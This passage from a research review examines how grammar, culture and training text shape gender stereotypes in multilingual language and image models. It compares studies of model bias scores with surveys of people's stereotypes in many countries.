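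Grammar has a much clearer effect on how image generators portray people. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) used nouns whose grammatical gender goes against the stereotype, such as the feminine French noun "une sentinelle" (a guard). They generated 28,800 images with three models in April 2025, using prompts in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and their English and Chinese translations.

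| Nouns | Male images, gendered languages | Male images, English |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine noun, female stereotype | 74% | 23% |
| Feminine noun, male stereotype | 62% | 65% |

These figures are averages of the paper's detailed results. The abstract reports a larger effect for feminine nouns because it puts the share of women in the English images at 28%, while the detailed results average 35%.

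Two effects could explain the asymmetry. Averaged over the masculine and feminine noun groups, the gendered languages produced 24 points more men than English did. There was also a shift of about 27 points towards the noun's gender, which added men for masculine nouns and women for feminine ones. For feminine nouns, the two effects nearly cancel out. With Chinese as the baseline, the general shift towards men is about 12 points and the shift towards the noun's gender is about 30.

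This still doesn't show that grammar changes what a model associates with women. The French prompts used "un seul... engagé" for masculine nouns and "une seule... engagée" for feminine ones, and the image models in the study may have treated those endings as a description of the person. A language model may handle the same words differently.

### Hiding both the person and the job

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, November 2026) tries to remove the grammatical clue from the test. It uses 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, with 1,000 per language on each of gender, race and religion. Sun translated only the search terms, so the posts were originally written in each language. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype.

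For gender, Sun hid both the subject and the occupation, as in "____ trabaja como ____ en una empresa de tecnología" (____ works as ____ in a technology company). The model chose between "Él/ingeniero" and "Ella/ingeniera". Both pairs are grammatical, so gender agreement does not favor either one.

Six models answered each item ten times: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of them date from 2024 or earlier. If $X$ is the number of stereotypical answers, the score for an item is

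$$B=\frac{2\,|X-5|}{10}$$

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the score measures how consistently a model picks one side, but not which side it picks. A model that chooses the male engineer ten times scores 1, and so does one that chooses the female engineer ten times.

For the same reason, a model with no preference scores above zero. Ten coin flips often come out 6–4 or 7–3, and these splits raise the average whichever side has more.

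| Split of ten answers | Score | Probability with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 24.6% |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 41.0% |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 23.4% |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 8.8% |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 10–0 | 1 | 0.2% |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 63/256, or about 0.246. This average depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers per item, coin flips would give an average of only about 0.08.

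| Language | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | .247 | .245 | .257 |
| French | .250 | .285 | .317 |
| German | .285 | .323 | .350 |
| Spanish | .310 | .305 | .330 |

The English gender score is almost exactly what coin flips would produce, but the three open models averaged about .31 and the three commercial ones about .18. Independent answers should average at least .246 whatever the model prefers, because any preference makes the splits more uneven. The order of the options may explain why the commercial models scored below that over 1,000 items. Sun balanced the order, so a model that always picked the first option could split 5–5 on every item and score zero.

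### The same language in two countries

Half of the Spanish posts came from communities linked to Spain and half from those linked to Mexico. The English posts were split evenly between communities linked to Canada and those linked to Australia. Grammatical gender works the same way in both countries of each pair, so it cannot explain a difference between the two.

The gender score was .301 for posts from Spain and .319 for posts from Mexico, but .200 for Canada and .294 for Australia. The gap between Canada and Australia (.094) is larger than the gap between English and Spanish as a whole (.063), and the Australian posts scored higher than the German ones. Sun does not attribute these gaps to national culture, because the posts also differ in topic and wording. But the gaps show that scores can differ more between two sets of posts in one language, where the grammar is the same, than between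 two languages.

The results for race and religion also count against a grammatical explanation, since differences caused by grammatical gender should be largest for gender. Spanish scored higher than English by .063 for gender, but also by .060 for race and by .073 for religion, where the model chose between groups such as Christians and Muslims. French and German each differed from English less for gender than for race or religion. French also marks gender much as Spanish does, yet its gender score was nearly the same as that of English.

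The mix of negative and positive gender stereotypes in the posts could explain part of the Spanish result. In English, posts with negative stereotypes scored .293 and those with positive ones .200. Sun balanced the two kinds in English but not in the other languages. If the difference is the same in Spanish and all the Spanish posts contained negative stereotypes, the imbalance would add about .046 to the Spanish score, or nearly three-quarters of the gap with English.

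Hiding both words doesn't remove every effect of grammar. A model could get a high score just by choosing the masculine pair, such as "Él/ingeniero", for every job because masculine titles are more common. Reporting how often each model chose the masculine pair, and how often it chose the stereotypical one, would show whether this happened.

### How much grammar can account for

Grammar can explain most of the difference in how often a model's output shows a person's gender, as in the Dutch and Spanish translations. It can also explain large differences in raw scores, and probably nearly all of the contrast between English and German BERT. Researchers should therefore not treat such differences as cultural unless the test removes the clues to gender that come from grammatical agreement.

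Grammar probably explains much less of the variation in the stereotypes themselves. The rankings in EuroGEST were broadly similar with and without gendered adjectives and verbs, and Dutch grouped with French and Italian in StereoTales despite its different grammar. No study has yet reliably estimated what percentage of the variation grammar explains, partly because grammar, culture and the amount of training text all differ between languages.

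A test within one language could measure the effect of grammatical gender more directly than comparing languages. In Russian, the verb shows the speaker's gender in "I managed the team" but not in "I manage the team". Researchers could add "the man said" or "the woman said" to the present-tense sentence and compare the strength of the stereotype in the two tenses. Culture and training data would be the same for both, so a consistent difference would have to come from how the sentence expresses gender.

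## Whether model stereotypes match those of the people who speak the language

If grammar explains little of the variation between languages, a model's stereotypes may instead follow those of the people whose text it learned from. A model writing in German would then associate jobs and traits with men or women roughly as German speakers do. Psychologists have measured people's stereotypes in dozens of countries, and one study has compared them with text in 25 languages. Direct comparisons between people and language models are rarer, and the most detailed one includes only one European language, English.

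### What people in different countries believe

In 1995, a Gallup poll asked people in 22 countries about the typical traits of women and men. Christa Nater, Alice Eagly and colleagues asked again in 40 countries in 2023. The two surveys together had more than 25,000 respondents. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026) reports that most people in every country saw men as more agentic and women as more communal. In most countries, people considered women and men equal in competence, which included qualities such as intelligence and creativity.

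The strength of these beliefs depended on what women and men do in each country. The belief that women are more communal was more common where women work mainly in care and service jobs, and the belief that both are equally competent was more common where more women earn degrees. According to Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026), people in countries where women held more political power saw women as more communal, but not as more agentic. The researchers suggest this is because women in government tend to run departments for family and children, while men run finance and defence.

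Neither university's summary gives separate figures for European countries, but other studies name a few. PsyPost's *Gender-science stereotypes persist across the world* (2015) describes data from nearly 350,000 people in 66 countries, in which the Netherlands had the strongest association between science and men. National wealth doesn't seem to weaken such stereotypes. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* reports that text links beauty to women more strongly in more developed countries. Strong stereotypes in a model's Dutch or Swedish could therefore match those of the people who speak the language.

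People can also disagree about the direction of a stereotype. In *Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, French and Brazilian adults rated 56 occupations. Both groups associated surgeons and watchmakers with men, but one group associated cooks and pastry chefs more with men and the other more with women.

Attitudes to power also vary by region. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* measured whether people's attitudes to politicians in general were closer to their attitudes to male or female politicians. The more a region endorsed traditional gender roles, the more closely general attitudes matched those towards male rather than female politicians, with a correlation of 0.43, though the researchers call the size of this relationship uncertain. In *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?*, Kosakowska Berezecka (2024) found across 62 nations that people in more collectivist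 countries expected men to be more communal, but individualism did not predict how agentic people thought men should be.

### How women and men describe themselves

Actual personality differences are smaller than the stereotypes might suggest. Berkessel, Salwender and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Differences in Agency and Communion across 137 Nations*, analysed data from more than six million people and found that women were slightly more communal and slightly less agentic than men.

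Hofmann and Mõttus's *Speaking of gender* (2026) analyses a personality test taken by 755,307 people from 122 countries. The researchers assigned each person the main language of their country, 48 in all, and measured how gendered each language is using expert classifications, word vectors and ratings by three chatbots. On every measure, personality differences between women and men were larger for more gendered languages, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.59. The link was strongest for agreeableness, which covers trust, cooperation and compassion.

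These correlations describe how well a language predicts the size of the gender gap in personality, but the gap itself is small. Hofmann, interviewed in *Highly gendered languages are linked to larger personality differences* (Dolan, 2026), gave earlier estimates of the correlation between gender and personality, ranging from 0.05 in Thailand to 0.22 in Bulgaria, with the United States at 0.11. Based on the squared correlation, gender accounts for about 5% of the variation in personality in Bulgaria, compared with about 45% of the variation in height in the United States.

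The link with language remained when Hofmann and Mõttus controlled for individualism and attitudes to gender equality. But this link doesn't show that a gendered language makes women and men describe themselves differently, because a society with larger differences between women and men might instead have developed a more gendered language. Everyone took the test in English, which avoided translation problems but left out people who don't read English well.

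### Comparing text with its speakers

A language model learns about a society mostly through text, so it can match the stereotypes of a language's speakers only if those stereotypes appear in what they write. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested whether they do in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*. Fourteen of the languages are European: Croatian, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish and Swedish.

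The human data came from 657,335 people in 39 countries who took the Implicit Association Test between 2005 and 2016. Test takers sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, male words share a key with career words, and female words share the other with family words. In the other round, the pairings are swapped. Psychologists take slower answers in the swapped round as a sign that a person associates men with careers and women with family. The participants also reported how strongly they associated "career" and "family" with each gender.

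Lewis and Lupyan then measured the same association in word vectors trained on film subtitles and on Wikipedia in each language. For languages with gendered nouns, they compared male words with masculine nouns and female words with feminine ones, so that grammatical agreement would not create the association. They also counted how many job titles have separate male and female forms, such as "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how each measure correlated with people's associations in the countries where the language is dominant.

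| Measure of the language | Languages | Implicit association | Stated association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career–family link in subtitles | 20 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Career–family link in Wikipedia | 25 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Share of job titles with gendered forms | 25 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

All three correlations with the implicit test were statistically reliable, but none of the correlations with people's stated associations were. A model that learned the text perfectly might therefore match how quickly people pair words but not what they say they believe. Lewis and Lupyan suggest that their question about stated associations may have been too coarse to detect a link.

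The estimates are rough because they rest on so few languages. The 95% confidence interval for the Wikipedia correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so text could account for between 1% and 55% of the differences in implicit associations. The participants also took the test in English, even in countries where most people speak another language. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this made a link with the participants' native languages harder to find.

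### What the correlations show about cause

Lewis and Lupyan write that their correlations cannot distinguish between three possibilities. Text may reflect the stereotypes that people already have. People may also learn stereotypes from text, since a child who often reads about male executives could come to associate men with careers. Or something else may affect both the text and people's stereotypes. Countries with older populations had stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.61), and richer countries had stronger stereotypes in their text (0.58).

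Features such as grammatical gender change slowly and don't depend on what a writer wants to say. For example, a Spanish text that encourages men to become nurses still has to use gendered forms. If such features predict people's associations, that suggests language has some influence on those associations and doesn't only reflect opinion.

The results only partly support this argument. Gendered job titles predicted implicit associations, but grammatical gender, which is harder to change, did not. Job titles can change within a generation, so a society that pays more attention to gender might also keep more separate titles for women and men. The result for grammatical gender is uncertain, because a comparison of 12 gendered languages with 13 others could easily miss a moderate effect.

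A study described by the British Psychological Society found more gender prejudice in text written in gendered languages, even after controlling for national differences in development and gender equality. This is compatible with Lewis and Lupyan's result, because they compared people's reaction times, not text. Some of the extra prejudice may also come from grammatical agreement, which is known to distort word vectors.

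Lewis and Lupyan also compared British and American English, which have the same grammar. They used 31 versions of the implicit test on subjects such as money and love or technology and nature. British participants tended to have the stronger association where British text did, with a correlation of about 0.3. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but the associations in text could still be either a cause or an effect of those in people.

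In a Carnegie Mellon University news release, Lupyan said that the fact that the link persisted under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". Lewis was more cautious, noting that critics consider the implicit test unreliable and calling for experiments and studies over time. One useful experiment would test bilingual people in both their languages.

A language model would learn a similar association from text whether the text shapes its speakers' stereotypes or reflects them. It is less certain whether a modern chatbot behaves like these word vectors, because Lewis and Lupyan trained on one language at a time, while a chatbot is trained on many languages together and then trained further on how to answer.

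### Models and people on the same questionnaire

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compared six models with people on a personality questionnaire. The team, from KAIST in South Korea, tested the models in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese in January 2026. They told each model that it was a hiring manager who had decided to hire "Candidate A", and gave no other information except the candidate's sex. The model then rated the candidate on 100 statements, and the researchers repeated this 400 times for each sex, language and model.

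The human baseline came from an earlier study of 347,192 people in 48 countries who had answered the same questionnaire about themselves. For both people and models, the researchers measured the difference between women and men as

$$d=\frac{M_{\text{women}}-M_{\text{men}}}{(SD_{\text{women}}+SD_{\text{men}})/2}$$

where $M$ is the average score and $SD$ the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The main results are for emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. A positive number means that women scored higher.

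| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, about themselves** | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

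Across the 48 countries, the human figures ranged from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The models' figures ranged from 0.06 to 2.04, a spread about 2.5 times as wide. Choi and colleagues conclude that models extend human diversity at both ends rather than reproduce it.

Most of the extra width comes from differences between models. In English alone, the models' scores run from 0.06 to 1.76. Five of the six models varied less across the four languages than people did across the 48 countries, and GPT-5.2 varied only slightly more. A company's choice of model would therefore affect the result more than the choice of language would for most of these models.

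The models also mostly failed to reproduce how the human baselines differed across the four languages. Only Gemini's scores put the languages in the same order as the human scores, from English (highest) to Korean (lowest). With six models and 24 possible orders, at least one exact match would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Claude scored highest in Korean, the language with the lowest human score.

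The exact ratios are hard to interpret because the people described themselves, while the models described a stranger. A model can exaggerate the real difference between women and men and still agree with what most people believe about it. Asking Koreans to rate a newly hired woman or man they had never met would be a better test of whether Claude's stereotype is stronger than theirs.

The other problem is that the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ when the answers come from people, but only how consistent the model is when they are repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose women score 3.6 and men 3.4 on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.2 points. If the standard deviation is 0.5, $d$ is 0.4, but if a very consistent model has a standard deviation of 0.1, $d$ is 2.0. Choi and colleagues report that the overall pattern held with other effect-size formulas, though a comparison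 of the gaps in points would be easier to interpret.

The content of the stereotype also changed with the language. Claude's ranking of the 16 emotionality statements, from most to least gendered, was similar in English and Japanese (a correlation of 0.83) but not reliably so in English and Korean (0.26). A model's average score could therefore match that of people in a country even if the model exaggerated some traits and missed others. Syn-Pro's Japanese score was close to the human one because it overstated the gender difference in sentimentality and understated those in fearfulness and anxiety.

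### Less direct comparisons for Europe

The strongest associations that Rowe and colleagues found in European languages, such as empathy with women and toughness with men, broadly agree with the polls. Only the direction of the associations can be compared, because the polls and the sentence probabilities have no common scale.

Competence may be an exception. People in most countries now consider women and men equally competent, but in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, older GPT models used words for ability mostly for men in English, French and Spanish. One possible reason is that training text spans decades, whereas the 2023 poll measured current opinion. People may also give a pollster a more egalitarian answer than their writing suggests. Repeating the word test on current models would show whether the mismatch still exists.

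Pauli and colleagues measured the gender gap in GPT-5 mini's persuasive messages in 15 languages, most of them European. The gap did not correlate with the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index for the countries where people speak those languages. This is some evidence against a close match between models and societies. However, the instructions were in English, and the index measures inequality rather than belief. The Dutch result for science suggests that inequality and belief can differ a lot.

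Other studies don't establish whether models' stereotypes match those of people in Europe. Kazemi and colleagues compared models directly with people, but not in any European country. Sun compared posts linked to Spain and Mexico, and Le Jeune and colleagues used British raters, but neither study measured how widely people in each country share the stereotypes.

### Telling local stereotypes apart

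SHADES, a dataset that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2025, is better suited to such a comparison. It has 728 short statements in 16 languages, and people judged in which of 37 regions each one is a recognised stereotype. The stereotype that Mexicans are lazy, for example, is recognised in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China. *The Missing Minimal Pair* describes a release of the dataset with 304 stereotypes as templates, so that researchers can swap in a different group.

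Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, used SHADES to test whether models can match stereotypes to countries. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.2 whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given statement as a stereotype. The prompts were in English, Dutch or Chinese and included a definition and two worked examples.

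The models labelled far too many statements as recognised stereotypes. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes in the United States, while Mistral rejected 21%, Llama 16% and Qwen 13%. Every statement in SHADES is a stereotype somewhere, so a model that flags any insulting generalisation regardless of country would produce this result.

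A prompt in the local language did not reliably solve the problem. It did significantly better than an English prompt in four of eight comparisons for the Dutch and Chinese contexts. But Dutch prompts also improved the answers about the United States, which is hard to explain by better access to Dutch culture. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models treat any stereotype as a problem, wherever it comes from. Their reading of the models' explanations partly supports this, since GPT-5.2, Mistral and Qwen often gave generic reasons in English and reasons that took more account of the country in Dutch.

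Further training on Dutch instructions unrelated to stereotypes also helped. With the best Dutch dataset, Qwen's score for the Netherlands rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. However, more data did not always help, and English instructions produced similar gains for the United States. The extra training may therefore have weakened the effect of safety training instead of adding cultural knowledge.

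Recognising a stereotype is different from reproducing it. A model could wrongly label a stereotype as common in the Netherlands and still write Dutch stories that follow real Dutch stereotypes. The test also covers many social groups and gives no separate result for gender. It is good evidence that a model cannot reliably identify what people in a country believe, but weak evidence about the associations in the model's own writing.

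### Whether associations travel between languages

A model whose stereotypes closely match those of a language's speakers could still have carried them over from English instead of learning them from the speakers' text. Stereotypes that differ between countries are more informative. French and Brazilian adults hold different gender stereotypes about cooks and pastry chefs, so researchers could ask a model for stories about both jobs in French and in Brazilian Portuguese. If the characters' gender changed with the language as it did in the survey, the model probably learned from local text. If it stayed the same, transfer from English would be more likely.

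There is some evidence that stereotypes transfer between languages in models. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which stereotypes from one language influenced a model's output in others. Tumurchuluun and colleagues describe research which found that when Llama 2 processes prompts in languages other than English, its internal representations are closer to English than to the language of the prompt. English associations could therefore easily influence its output in other languages.

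In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained six small models from scratch to study the effect of mixing languages. They trained one model each on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, using 52 billion tokens per model. They trained the sixth on about the same total amount of text, split equally among the five languages. All six had nearly the same size and design, which avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between commercial models.

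The researchers tested the models on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, both translated from English with DeepL. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one of which follows a stereotype while the other doesn't. In every language, the multilingual model had less bias on CrowS-Pairs and higher overall accuracy on BBQ than the model trained on that language alone. This fits better with the idea that mixing languages dilutes associations specific to one of them than with the idea that each language adds its stereotypes to the others, which should have increased the bias.

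The multilingual model's lower bias score may also be due to poor language skills. It was trained on only about 10 billion tokens in each language. On a separate reading test with four answer choices, it averaged 28% correct, compared with 34% for the single-language models and 25% for random guessing. On BBQ, it did better when the right answer was "unknown" but worse when the text contained the answer. Training a German model on only 10 billion German tokens and comparing it with the multilingual one would separate the two explanations.

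The tests add uncertainty because they cover nine kinds of bias, so the overall result is not specific to gender. They also came from the United States and could miss a stereotype found only in Italy. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier review found 97% of the CrowS-Pairs items flawed. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that adding languages reduces gender stereotypes. By contrast, Rowe and colleagues found higher stereotype rates in model families covering more European languages, but those families also differed in their training data and design, so that comparison is also inconclusive.

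Later results suggest that transfer is incomplete. Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off internal features and found that few had similar effects across languages. Claude's stereotype in Korean also doesn't look like a simple copy of the English one, because it was stronger and involved different statements. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the association from English text, and that safety training, done mostly in English, may not have suppressed it in other languages. If so, a model could learn a stereotype in English and still show it more strongly in a language whose speakers hold it less.
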